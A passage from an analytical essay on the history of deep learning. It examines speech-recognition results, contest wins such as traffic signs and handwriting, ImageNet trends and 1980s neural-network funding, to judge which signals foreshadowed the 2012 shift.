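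In the mid-1990s, many researchers saw hybrids as promising for large vocabularies, but this view did not last. Teams could easily spread the training of a GMM-HMM over many computers, and they could adapt it to a new speaker more easily than a network. By about 1999, according to Dahl and colleagues, researchers were moving networks into a lesser role, using them to produce extra inputs for a conventional recogniser.

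Hinton, Deng and colleagues later judged, in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), that the gains from networks with one hidden layer were "not sufficiently large to seriously challenge GMMs". They blamed the hardware and learning algorithms of the time, which could not train many layers on a lot of data. They had an interest in this explanation because their own method used many layers. The 1994 figures support their judgment of the gains for networks used alone, but it seems a little harsh for networks combined with a GMM-HMM.

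### From phones to telephone calls

The second attempt began with recognizing phones, the individual sounds of speech. At a 2009 workshop on deep learning for speech at the NIPS machine learning conference, Toronto researchers presented networks with up to eight hidden layers, trained one layer at a time before the final backpropagation. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) acknowledged in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the result on the TIMIT benchmark was only slightly better than that of the best previous single system.

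An outsider at the end of 2009 would have had little reason for excitement. Neural networks had been competitive on TIMIT before. In a comparison that Hinton and colleagues later compiled, a recurrent network without the new training had a phone error rate of 26.1%, close to the 25.6% of one GMM-HMM. A deep network reached 22.4%, but a GMM-HMM with all the tuning normally reserved for large vocabularies reached 21.7%. Deep networks then reached 20.7% with less heavily processed input. The lead alternated between the two approaches by margins of about one percentage point, and improvements on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks.

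The first result on a large vocabulary came from Microsoft, where George Dahl of Toronto was an intern. He and his colleagues used 24 hours of spoken queries to a mobile search service, full of background noise, accents and hesitation. Their network got 69.6% of test sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8% for the GMM-HMM, a 16% cut in sentence errors. The journal received the paper in September 2010 and put it online in April 2011, so it counts from the later date under the rules of the test.

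Dahl and colleagues built their GMM-HMM baseline with some care, which matters because a gain over a weak baseline would mean little. They tuned the number of states and Gaussians, then trained the mixtures to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as to describe the sounds. Without that last step, the baseline got 60.4% of sentences right. An earlier system had reached 62.9% using 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 hours of partly checked recordings, so the baseline was respectable for a system trained on 24 hours of speech.

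The team's biggest single improvement came from using shared triphone states as outputs, which the 1990s hybrids had avoided. A network with one hidden layer got 59.3% of the development sentences right with simple phone states as outputs and 68.1% with 761 shared triphone states, already ahead of the tuned GMM-HMM at 65.5%. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points.

In August 2011, Seide, Li and Yu, also at Microsoft, moved to Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. They used over 300 hours of training speech, more than 9,000 triphone states and up to nine hidden layers. The word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. On four other tasks that matched the training data less well, errors fell by 22 to 28%. These gains are reassuring because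 a system merely fitted to one benchmark would be expected to improve much less on other tasks.

Yu, Seide and Li (2012) presented the work to machine learning researchers in early summer 2012, in a short paper with the same title. By then the cuts in error rate on the other test sets, including voicemail and teleconferences, were 26 to 32%.

The joint paper by Hinton and colleagues came from researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It appeared in a magazine issue dated November 2012, after the last cut-off date, so it can be used only to locate earlier evidence. The table gives its main results, with the relative error reductions added.

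| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | GMM-HMM, same data | GMM-HMM, more data | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) | about 33% |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) | 32% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | | 7% |
| Mobile search (Microsoft), sentence errors | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | | 16% |
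| Voice input (Google) | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) | 23% |
| YouTube (Google) | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | | 9% |

The cuts compare the network with a GMM-HMM trained on the same data, except for Google's voice input, where the rival had more.

The Switchboard rows contain the strongest argument against the headline figure. The comparison system with a 27.4% error rate processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. Microsoft's best GMM-HMM, which was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to the speaker and processed each recording several times, reached 18.6%. The network matched that system with a simpler procedure and less than a sixth of the speech, which was impressive, but it barely improved on Microsoft's previous lowest error rate.

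Platt recalled in Communications of the ACM that speech recognition had been "stuck at about 24% for more than a decade" until the network brought the error rate to about 16%. Those figures fit the second test set, but he left out that the larger GMM-HMM had reached 17.1% on it. Groups with enough speech data and computing power could make progress without neural networks.

### Depth, data and repetition

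The Switchboard experiments also indicate what the 1990s design lacked. Each step below, again from the joint paper, changes one part of the system, and all the systems use the same 309 hours.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one frame | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, 11 frames | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, 11 frames | 45.1 | 19.6% |
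| Same, after the network relabels the training frames | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| Same, without its smallest weights | 15.2 | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer and a window of frames is close to the 1994 hybrid, apart from its size and its triphone outputs. Even when trained on 75 times as much speech, it beat the Gaussian mixtures by only 6%. Depth made a larger difference, since a network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights made 24% fewer errors than the one with a single hidden layer.

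Depth also seems to have mattered more when there was more data. On the 24-hour search task, Dahl and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a single-layer network that had slightly more weights, and the deeper network made only about 5% fewer errors. The comparison with the task that had more data is loose, because the tasks differ and one measure counts sentences while the other counts words. Still, an observer should have been looking for this pattern, because it implies that the advantage of depth would continue to grow with more data.

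Doubling the labelled search data from 24 to 48 hours raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%, whereas adding unlabelled speech for the layer-by-layer training stage introduced in 2006 raised it only to 69.8%. A reader in 2011 could have concluded from these results that labelled data mattered more than the 2006 method. On Switchboard, omitting that stage worsened results by less than one percentage point.

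In *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* (2015), Li Deng of Microsoft wrote that nobody had seen this kind of improvement before in speech recognition, and that deep networks' margin over GMM-HMMs grew steadily as Microsoft went from TIMIT to voice search to Switchboard. Microsoft's figures show this growth, but the pattern does not hold across companies. Google's YouTube network was trained on 1,400 hours of speech and cut errors by only 9%. The gain may have been smaller because the network's designers kept its hidden layers small to limit the computation needed for 17,552 outputs, and because both it and the system it was compared with already used speaker adaptation. Switchboard may also have been an unusually favourable case.

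Repetition by competing groups only partly distinguishes the two episodes. Hybrids in the 1990s had support from Berkeley, SRI and Cambridge, and the later groups were not fully independent, as Toronto students had worked at several of the companies. The clearer difference is that the later companies were replacing part of their own commercial recognisers, and they had less reason than a university laboratory to overstate the benefits of neural networks.

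| What an outsider could see | End of 1989 | End of 1998 | End of 2009 | End of 2011 | End of August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone against a tuned GMM-HMM | early experiments | loses on Resource Management | slightly ahead, on phones | ahead by 16 to 33% | ahead by 16 to 33% |
| Benefit from many layers | untested | mostly one or two layers | on phones | on two large vocabularies | on two large vocabularies |
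| Margin grows with data | unknown | unknown | unknown | at Microsoft | at Microsoft |
| Large gains at a second company | none | none | none | unclear | unclear |

The last row is unclear because the joint paper was published too late, and IBM's and Google's results count only from the dates of their own publications.

Special hardware cut training time from months to days in both periods. Dahl and colleagues needed about four days to train their system with a GPU and estimated three months without one. The 1994 team needed a day or two with its signal processors, and training on a workstation would have taken some months. The speed-up was at least as large in 1994, but the network trained then had only 300,000 weights, while Dahl's had about 19 million.

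### Scoring the speech signal

The threshold, which requires groups to "beat the conventional recogniser", leaves unclear whether the network must replace the Gaussian mixtures or may only help somewhere in the system.

If the signal requires the network to replace the existing models, it was absent in 1998, because the network performed worse than they did when used alone. It is also hard to call the signal present in August 2012, because Microsoft easily met the requirement on Switchboard but no second group did. IBM's gain on broadcast news was 7%, below the required 10%. Google's voice recordings were private, and the Toronto results on TIMIT measured recognition of phones (individual speech sounds) and beat the best GMM-HMM by only about 5%. Under this requirement, the signal appears in none of the episodes, so it can't help estimate the odds of a shift.

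If any use of a network counts, the signal was present by the end of 2011, because Microsoft's result and one from a separate group, Mikolov and co-workers (2010), meet the requirement for two groups. Mikolov's group used a recurrent network as the language model and did not change how sounds were scored. They reported about 18% fewer word errors on a Wall Street Journal task when both language models were trained on the same text, and about 5% fewer on a harder test.

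The same leniency must then apply to the 1990s. Renals and colleagues' mixed system beat the conventional one by well over a tenth. They also cited improvements by Robinson and by a third group, but did not repeat the figures. A few error rates from 1992 conference papers would show whether either of those improvements also passes the test.

The lenient reading is closer to the threshold's wording, so it seems right to record the signal as present before the shift and undecided for 1998. It was probably absent for 1989, because most early hybrids used small vocabularies. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7 if only one group met the threshold in the 1990s, and 1.3 if two did.

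A stricter threshold would have worked much better. If the signal had required a network to replace the mixtures and cut errors by a fifth on a public benchmark, it would have been absent in 1998 and 2009 and clearly present from August 2011. But this threshold relies on hindsight, so it deserves the same caution as the switch from general computing costs to GPU training time.

### From speech to photographs

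Success in speech recognition did not guarantee success in object recognition. The GMM-HMM had dominated speech recognition for about two decades without becoming the usual way to recognise objects, so a sceptic in 2012 could have said that speech had always had its own methods.

The sceptic could also have pointed out that in speech, the network was one component of a working system. The hidden Markov model still handled timing, and the language model ruled out unlikely words. A network in the ImageNet contest had no comparable support. The speech networks also took only a few hundred numbers as input at a time, while AlexNet's input was about 350 times larger.

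The amount of labelled data gave an even better reason for doubt. The 309 hours of Switchboard speech contain about 111 million frames, each labelled with one of 9,304 states, and each label carries about 13 bits. The speech network had 45 million weights, so it had about 33 bits of label information per weight, compared with 0.2 for AlexNet. The speech figure is inflated because neighbouring frames often have the same label, but even if only one frame in ten carried new information, it would still be about 15 times AlexNet's. Someone who knew both fields could reasonably have predicted that a network of AlexNet's size would overfit.

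Speech engineers had designed their input features to suit Gaussian mixtures and to discard whatever seemed irrelevant, much as vision researchers had designed SIFT. Deep networks did better with less processed input. On TIMIT, replacing the usual features with a plainer description of the spectrum lowered the phone error rate by 1.7 points. Adjustments for differences between speakers helped deep networks less than they helped Gaussian mixtures and shallow networks, presumably because the deep networks' lower layers learned to compensate for those differences. If a network could replace decades of feature design in speech, it could at least plausibly do the same in vision.

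Neural networks' rivals in speech and image recognition shared a component, the Gaussian mixture. Fisher vectors, which were among the strongest hand-designed features for photographs in 2012, usually use one to model typical image patches. A mixture describes each region of its space separately, so it needs a great many bell curves to fit a complicated shape. Hinton and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect neural networks to do better on speech, and their argument isn't specific to sound.

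The speech results were most useful as evidence against the objection that a neural network could not beat a well-tuned rival on a large, realistic task. That objection was sound in 1998 and still reasonable at the end of 2009, but hard to defend after August 2011. The results were much less informative about the kind of network that won in 2012, because Microsoft's Switchboard networks connected every unit to every unit in the next layer and used no convolution. Earlier speech researchers had tried convolution across time and abandoned it, probably because the hidden Markov model already handled variations in timing.

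## Contest wins before 2012

Most of the speech results came from teams that had built both the neural network and the conventional recogniser it beat. Open contests largely avoid that weakness, because each method has advocates who want it to win and the organisers withhold the answers used for scoring. Under the test, the signal is present if neural networks came first in at least two open contests, on different tasks, within three years.

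### How to count contest wins

Because winners publish lists of their wins and hardly anyone publishes their defeats, the count has to start from the contests. This would mean listing every open contest in the proceedings of the main conferences on document analysis, neural networks, computer vision and medical imaging, and only then looking up who won.

For each contest, the record needs the date the results became public, the number of entries using each method, and the lowest error rate of a neural network and of any other method. The number of entries matters because a method that supplies most of them will often win without being better. If neural networks make up a share $f_i$ of the entries in contest $i$, and the choice of method makes no difference, the expected number of neural network wins is

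$$\sum_i f_i$$

Contest wins are evidence for neural networks only if there are more of them than chance would produce. If one in seven entries is a neural network and every entry is equally likely to win, a single win is mildly surprising, but three wins in three contests would happen by luck only once in 343 times.

The margin should be relative. If $e_{\text{net}}$ is the error rate of the best network and $e_{\text{other}}$ that of the best other system, then

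$$m = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{net}}}{e_{\text{other}}}$$

is the share of the rival's errors that the network avoided. A gain of two percentage points means much more when the rival has an error rate of 4% than when it has one of 28%.

A contest's difficulty and the attention it drew are harder to express as numbers. For image contests, image size, the number of categories and the score of a standard method that needs little computation give some idea of difficulty. The number of teams gives some idea of attention, but it also matters whether the people who would have to change their methods were there to see the result.

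### Handwriting

A recurrent network won the Arabic handwriting recognition contest at the 2009 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR). Each image showed the name of a Tunisian town or village, and the system had to match it to one of 937 listed names and give the postcode. Graves explained in *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* that most systems first extracted features designed for a particular alphabet and then passed them to a hidden Markov model. His network learned directly from the pixels of 30,000 images. It scanned each image from all four corners, so its response at any point could depend on everything around that point, and then condensed the result into a sequence of characters.

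*Arabic Handwriting Recognition Competition* (Märgner, 2009) reports that seven groups entered 17 systems and that more than 82 groups worldwide were using the same collection of images. An earlier version of the network had recognised 91.4% of the words in data from a previous Arabic contest, compared with 87.2% for that contest's winner, which is about a third fewer errors. The network's developers ran this comparison themselves.

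Variants of the system also won other handwriting contests at the same conference. The signal was present at the end of 2009 only if reading a second script counts as a different task. Reading a second script seems too close to reading the first, so these wins are better counted as one.

Chinese was a harder test because of its many characters. *Chinese handwriting recognition contest 2010* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2010) describes a contest with 3,755 characters, to which four groups submitted nine systems. One part used recorded pen movements and the other used only images. All the systems used traditional methods, according to Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016). A year later, at ICDAR 2011, a convolutional network from IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, took first place in recognition from images.

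Zhang and colleagues wrote that deep learning gradually came to dominate this series of contests, but their evidence includes the 2013 contest, which the test excludes. By August 2012, an observer could have seen one year with no networks and a network winning the next. ILSVRC likewise had no networks in 2011 and a winning network in 2012.

The result also showed that a large number of categories was not in itself an obstacle for neural networks, which weakened one reason to doubt that they could win ILSVRC. The Chinese contest had almost four times as many categories as ILSVRC, although characters are much more uniform than photographs of dogs.

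### The traffic sign contest of 2011

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is the most informative of these contests because its organisers published detailed results and tested people on the same images. They extracted 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of road sign from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The systems only had to name the sign in each picture, not find it on the road. The organisers also supplied sets of hand-designed features, so a team could enter without knowing image processing.

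The contest had an online round, which attracted more than 20 teams, and a final in August 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reported on the online round, and *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) gave the results of the final. The table converts their accuracy figures to error rates.

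| System | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, convolutional networks | 1.02% | 0.54% |
| New York University, convolutional network | 1.03% | 1.69% |
| Best support vector machine | 2.12% | |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) | | 3.86% |
| Organisers' simple linear classifier | 3.68% | 4.32% |
| People, average | about 1.2% | 1.16% |
| Best person | | 0.78% |

The average accuracy for people in the first round is approximate because the organisers' figure of 99.81% looks like a misprint. They ranked people below the two networks, which scored about 98.98%, so they probably meant 98.81%.

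The first round gives the most useful comparison. Two teams on different continents, using separately written programs, had almost the same error rate, differing by perhaps one image in 12,500. Both made about half as many errors as the best support vector machine. If only IDSIA had done well, its engineering skill might have explained the result, but that explanation is much less likely with two teams. The round was flawed because teams could at first submit as often as they liked, and a few submitted many small variations, in effect tuning their systems on the test images. The organisers then limited everyone to ten submissions.

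The final was a cleaner test because it took place live and used new images. IDSIA's margin over the random forest was 86%, but this probably exaggerates the advantage of neural networks. The support vector machine's first-round error rate would easily have beaten the random forest in the final, but it is not among the final's three best systems, so its team either didn't take part or did much worse. Comparing IDSIA's score in the final with the support vector machine's in the first round gives a margin of about 75%. This figure is rough because the test images differed, but all of these margins are large.

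### Better than people

IDSIA's network also had a lower error rate than people. To measure average human performance, the organisers had 32 people each classify about 400 images. They also gave eight people a trial test of 500 images, and the best of them went on to classify all 12,630 test images. That person got about 99 wrong, and IDSIA's system got 68 wrong.

Stallkamp and colleagues compared IDSIA's system with the best person using McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. The test gave a probability of 0.014 that a difference this large would arise by chance. But it assumes that the images are independent, and the organisers took 30 images of each sign as the car approached it, so the 12,630 images show only 421 different signs. A single overexposed sign accounted for more than 15% of IDSIA's errors. The difference of about 30 images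 between the system and the best person could therefore come from very few signs, which makes the evidence that the system did better weaker than the probability suggests. The evidence that IDSIA beat the random forest is much stronger, because they differed by about 420 images.

The comparison with people is weak evidence of whether a shift was coming. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, where the digits were often too blurred or too small to read. People had no trouble with the overexposed diamond-shaped sign that the network got wrong. They also saw only isolated, cropped pictures, without the context a driver would have. Computers can beat people at such a task without being close to recognising objects in general.

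The simple linear classifier is a better guide to how hard the task was. It got 95.68% of the signs right in the final with little computation, which Stallkamp and colleagues found striking given how much computing power the networks needed in training and in use. An engineer designing a driver assistance system in 2011 could reasonably have preferred the linear classifier. The contest showed that networks were more accurate on small, tidy pictures for which hand-designed features already worked well.

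IDSIA's networks were also between those of the 1990s and AlexNet in size. Each took a 48-by-48-pixel colour image as input and had three convolutional layers. A rough count from the published layer sizes gives each network about 1.5 million weights, 25 times as many as LeNet-5 and one-fortieth as many as AlexNet. One network took about two hours to train and the whole committee about 50 hours, which implies about 25 networks.

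### Other wins up to August 2012

Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) lists four contests that his laboratory won with this kind of network. Two were the Chinese character and traffic sign contests. The third, at the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI), was in tracing cell boundaries in microscope images. Schmidhuber dated this win to 1 March in one place and to May in another, both before the cut-off. He was describing his own laboratory's success, so the organisers' ranking would be better evidence of the win and its margin. The fourth contest, on detecting cancer in tissue images, is dated 10 September 2012, ten days after the cut-off.

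In 2011, a different laboratory won a transfer learning challenge presented at a machine learning workshop. In transfer learning, a system uses what it has learned from one set of tasks to do better on another. Bengio (2013) reported in *Deep Learning of Representations* that the winning system was trained one layer at a time without labels, as Hinton's group had proposed in 2006. Spike-and-slab sparse coding won a second challenge that year. It also learned its features from unlabelled data, but it was a statistical model rather than a neural network in the usual sense, so it is safer not to count it as a neural network win.

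The Netflix Prize is the hardest case to classify. Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its predictions of customers' film ratings, and the team that won in 2009 blended the predictions of hundreds of models. Bengio called one component, the restricted Boltzmann machine, a "crucial part" of the winning entry. This machine is a shallow network with one layer of hidden units, but Hinton's group stacked several of them to make deep networks.

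Bengio was a leading advocate of neural networks, so his judgement needs checking. The obvious check is to remove the restricted Boltzmann machines from the blend, refit the weights of the other models, and measure the rise in error. If the error hardly changes, the networks were one component among many. Even a large rise would not make this a win for neural networks, since the blend would presumably also get worse without some of its other models.

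If Netflix counts as a win, the signal was present at the end of 2009, because neural networks had won on two clearly different tasks, Arabic handwriting and film ratings, within three years. If Netflix does not count, and the handwriting wins count as one task, the signal was absent. Excluding Netflix seems fairer under the rule that a neural network must come first.

| Results public | Contest | Winning method | Counts as a neural network win |
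|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Arabic handwriting | Recurrent network | Yes |
| 2009 | Netflix Prize | Blend including shallow networks | Doubtful |
| 2010 | Chinese handwriting | Traditional methods | No |
| 2010 | ILSVRC | Hand-designed features | No |
| May 2011 | Chinese handwriting, images | Convolutional network | Yes |
| 2011 | Transfer learning, first challenge | Layer-by-layer training | Yes |
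| August 2011 | Traffic signs | Convolutional networks | Yes |
| 2011 | ILSVRC | Hand-designed features | No |
| Spring 2012 | Cell boundaries | Convolutional network | Yes, on the winner's account |
| September 2012 | Cancer detection | Convolutional network | No, too late |
| October 2012 | Merck drug activity | Deep network | No, too late |

The signal was clear by the end of 2011, even without the transfer learning challenge. The table surely omits contests that neural networks entered and lost, because most of its rows come from accounts by people who worked on neural networks. One example is PASCAL VOC, the other main yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, whose winners in these years relied on hand-designed features.

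### The Merck contest and the cut-off

In the autumn of 2012, the drug company Merck offered a prize for software that could predict which molecules might make useful drugs. Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* that a team of Hinton's students had won in October. They had entered at the last minute and used no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Their dataset was also relatively small, and neural networks were not expected to do well on it.

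This result would be excellent evidence that neural networks could succeed outside images and speech, but it has to be left out because nobody could have known it at the end of August 2012. Histories of deep learning often mention it together with AlexNet, so a rater working from one could easily treat both as part of one wave of success that was already visible. The cancer detection contest is even more tempting to include because it missed the cutoff by only ten days. Leaving both out changes little, since the signal was already present without them.

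The article also suggests that the earlier wins had received little attention. Anthony Goldbloom, the head of Kaggle, which ran the Merck contest, told Markoff that it was "the first time that deep learning won". He may have meant only contests on his own site. If he meant contests in general, he had missed the wins of 2011 even though his company ran contests. The article did mention the traffic sign contest, but it was published 15 months after that contest's final, when AlexNet had already won.

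### Contests in the earlier episodes

In the late 1980s, there were few open contests with hidden test answers for neural networks to win. The Bell Laboratories team, for example, tested its 1989 digit reader on its own split of the data. A lack of wins in that period provides almost no evidence about the method, so the end of 1989 is best left unscored.

The best-known contest of the next episode was the Santa Fe time-series competition of 1991 to 1992. Entrants received measurements from several sources and had to predict how each series would continue. In one task, they saw 1,000 readings of a laser's brightness and had to forecast the next 100. Eric Wan of Stanford won that task with a neural network whose connections combined several recent values instead of only the latest one. Other neural networks in the contest made very poor forecasts, so a count of neural network results needs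 to include every entry, not just the winner.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which supplied the digits for MNIST, compared character recognition systems for the Census Bureau in 1992 and 1994. Neural networks competed with nearest-neighbour and statistical classifiers. The task was closer to object recognition than the laser series was. Sorting the systems in the institute's reports by method would show whether a neural network came first and by how much.

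That could change whether the signal counts as present in the 1990s. If the three years have to end at the cut-off date, only contests from 1996 to 1998 count for the end of 1998, which excludes all of these. If they can be any three years within the episode, Santa Fe provides one win and the institute's comparisons might provide the second. With 1989 unscored, the likelihood ratio is 2 if the signal was absent in the 1990s and 1 if it was present.

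A contest win in 2003, during the quiet years for neural networks, shows that they could beat strong competition without changing what most researchers used. In the feature selection challenge at the NIPS machine learning conference, entrants had to separate two classes in each of five datasets, where most of the measurements were useless or redundant. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang of Toronto won with an approach based on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many different settings of the weights instead of relying on one. Support vector machines were then near the height of their popularity, and most researchers did not move to neural networks in the next five years. A proper count of such wins would also need the margin from the organisers' report.

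### Two years of ILSVRC scores

A forecaster in August 2012 could also have looked at ILSVRC itself, where the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Both winning entries used hand-designed features. Another drop of 2.4 points would have given the 2012 winner an error rate of 23.4%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured how far AlexNet departed from this trend, using its 16.4% on the contest data alone. The answer depends on the scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. AI Impacts considered the raw error rate a poor choice, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than halving an error rate of 2%. It therefore also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error. If $g$ is the chosen scale and $e$ the best error rate of a year, the jump in years of earlier progress is

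$$J = \frac{g(e_{2012}) - g(e_{2011})}{g(e_{2011}) - g(e_{2010})} - 1$$

The 1 comes off because a year of ordinary progress was due anyway. The winners' scores reproduce the published figures of 3, 4 and 6 years:

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years |
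| 1/error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity. But the trend rests on only two scores, and a small change in one of them would change the answer greatly. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the jump on the raw scale would have been almost 8 years. At 24.6%, it would have been little more than one year. Only four teams took part in 2011, so a difference of that size could easily have come from which teams happened to enter.

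The jump is also part of the outcome, so it can't count as a signal. Before the cut-off, an outsider had only the trend, which predicted even the established methods' results poorly. In 2012, the best system with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, whereas the trend pointed to about 23.5%. Different entrants and test images may explain part of this, but there was no sign of the steady progress that a straight line assumes.

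### Whether large improvements are rare

Sevilla and colleagues remarked that drastic improvements over earlier results are not rare in machine learning. If so, a large winning margin in a contest is weak evidence of a coming shift. The 1994 speech hybrid, for example, made large gains, but no shift followed.

Their own examples, however, are all neural networks from the two or three years before AlexNet. They show instead that large improvements by neural networks were common just before 2012, which is roughly what one would expect if a shift was coming. A reader cannot tell from them how common such improvements were in 1995 or 2003, or with other methods.

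The choice of examples explains some of this. Sevilla and colleagues were asking whether deep learning began before AlexNet, so they looked for large systems that resembled it. A fair estimate would require listing each year's new records on a fixed set of benchmarks and counting how many cut the previous best error by, say, a quarter. If 2010 and 2011 had unusually many of these, mostly from neural networks, the cluster would be a signal even though no single record was.

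### What was different about the wins of 2011

Neural networks also won contests in 1992 and 2003, so a first place alone did not distinguish the deep learning breakthrough from earlier revivals. The margin of victory is not a reliable guide either, because it depends heavily on which rivals entered.

The range of tasks is a more promising signal. Within about a year, IDSIA won contests on Chinese characters, road signs and microscope images with the same basic design. These tasks have little in common except that they all use pictures, and the networks learned their features from the pixels each time. Wan's network was built for time series, and Neal and Zhang's entry depended on expert statistical modelling of fairly small datasets, so neither win gave much reason to expect the same program to succeed on an unrelated problem. The cheque reader of the 1990s also learned from pixels, but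 it succeeded only on characters.

New York University's result in the traffic sign contest strengthens the evidence, because a second group got similar accuracy with its own program. But apart from the transfer learning challenge, the image wins of 2011 and 2012 all came from one laboratory. Graves's Arabic reader was not fully independent of that laboratory either, because it used long short-term memory, which Schmidhuber had helped invent. A count of wins therefore overstates the amount of independent evidence.

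Some contests were also repeated. The Santa Fe competition and the 2003 challenge each took place once, so the losers had no second round in which to try the winner's method. The Chinese handwriting contest was held again after a year, and ILSVRC was held every year with the same kind of task. A win in a recurring contest puts more pressure on rivals to change their methods, and observers can see in later rounds whether they do. By August 2012 no neural network had won ILSVRC, so no such change was visible there.

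The wins also fell short of the outcome the test is meant to predict. AlexNet took in about 22 times as many numbers per picture as the road sign networks, and each sign was in the middle of its picture. The closest result on ordinary photographs came from outside the contests. Markoff reported that, in the summer of 2012, Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford used a cluster of 16,000 computers to train a system on 14 million pictures of 20,000 kinds of object. It identified only 15.8% of them correctly, but that was 70% better than the best previous system. This was a harder version of the ImageNet task, but the system needed far more hardware than most laboratories had.

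No team entered a deep neural network in ILSVRC's first two years, so the contest's early results were less discouraging for neural networks than they looked.

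## Company hiring, start-ups and research funding

A company that hires neural network researchers risks its own money on the method, so hiring could be stronger evidence than a contest win. Under the test, the signal is present if more companies were hiring these researchers, or selling neural networks as their main business, than five years earlier.

### The boom of the late 1980s

Interest in neural networks was very high by the end of the 1980s. In February 1989, the journalist Naomi Freundlich wrote that more than 100 companies were working on them, from small start-ups to IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments and Fujitsu, and that a recent meeting in San Diego had drawn 2,000 participants. Her article is reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*.

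The field had been tiny a few years earlier. Olazaran reported that one of the first neural network meetings had 60 participants in 1985 and 160 the next year, when the organisers had to turn people away. An international conference in San Diego attracted 1,500 people in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, management researchers at MIT, estimated from 2,740 abstracts that the research community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. By December 1990, about 300 companies worldwide were selling neural network products.

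Nobody seems to have counted the companies in 1984, but a field with 200 researchers in 1986 could hardly have supported a hundred companies two years earlier. The signal was therefore present at the end of 1989.

Most of the growth in neural network research in the 1980s came from newcomers. Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, and three quarters of them had entered the field since 1984. About 34% came from electrical engineering and 19% from the physical sciences, but only 18% from computer science. A physicist who took up neural networks enlarged the field without giving up a rival method of recognising images. The shift of 2013 happened because established vision groups such as Oxford's and Amsterdam's changed their methods, and there was little sign of such groups doing so in the 1980s.

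### The DARPA study and what it led to

The 1987 conference also caught DARPA's attention, and the agency commissioned a review, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes. The review's panels heard about 250 presentations in five months. The physicist Richard Feynman asked them what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew this, and how well other techniques did the same job.

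The panels' evidence on practical use was thin. Of 77 application projects, only four had produced a system in regular use:

- Nestor, a start-up in Rhode Island, had a program that judged the risk of loan applications.
- GTE was installing a monitor on a production line for fluorescent light bulbs.
- Intel had a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words.
- Telephone companies used a device with a single artificial neuron to stabilise voice signals on long-distance lines.

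The telephone device was probably the most successful commercially. But neither it nor GTE's monitor had hidden layers, so they did not depend on backpropagation, the method that had revived the field.

The more ambitious projects mostly did about as well as existing methods. One network used sonar to tell rocks from metal cylinders on the sea floor and was right 90% of the time, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory thought compared well with human operators and conventional programs. Another had the same error rate on spoken vowels as the best conventional classifier. These results justified more research but gave a company with a working system little reason to replace it.

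Freundlich wrote that the study recommended $400 million over eight years. Olazaran put the proposal at $390 million, or almost $49 million a year. DARPA had funded all artificial intelligence research at about that rate over the previous decade. Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer who directed the study, had wanted to ask for five times as much. He warned in its preface about hype and extravagant claims.

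Some of the people involved had a commercial interest in the outcome. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a neural network company called HNC, sat on one panel. Charles Elbaum of Nestor sat on another, and Nestor's co-founder Leon Cooper was a technical consultant. They were also among the people who knew most about the subject, so leaving them out would have been hard. Still, the size of the proposal is better evidence of enthusiasm than of what the networks could do.

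DARPA approved $33 million, a twelfth of the amount given in Popular Science. Sources from the time differ on how long the money had to last: 17 months in Garfinkel's *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain* (1988), two years in The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, and 28 months in Olazaran. Over 28 months, that is about $14 million a year, less than a third of the proposed rate.

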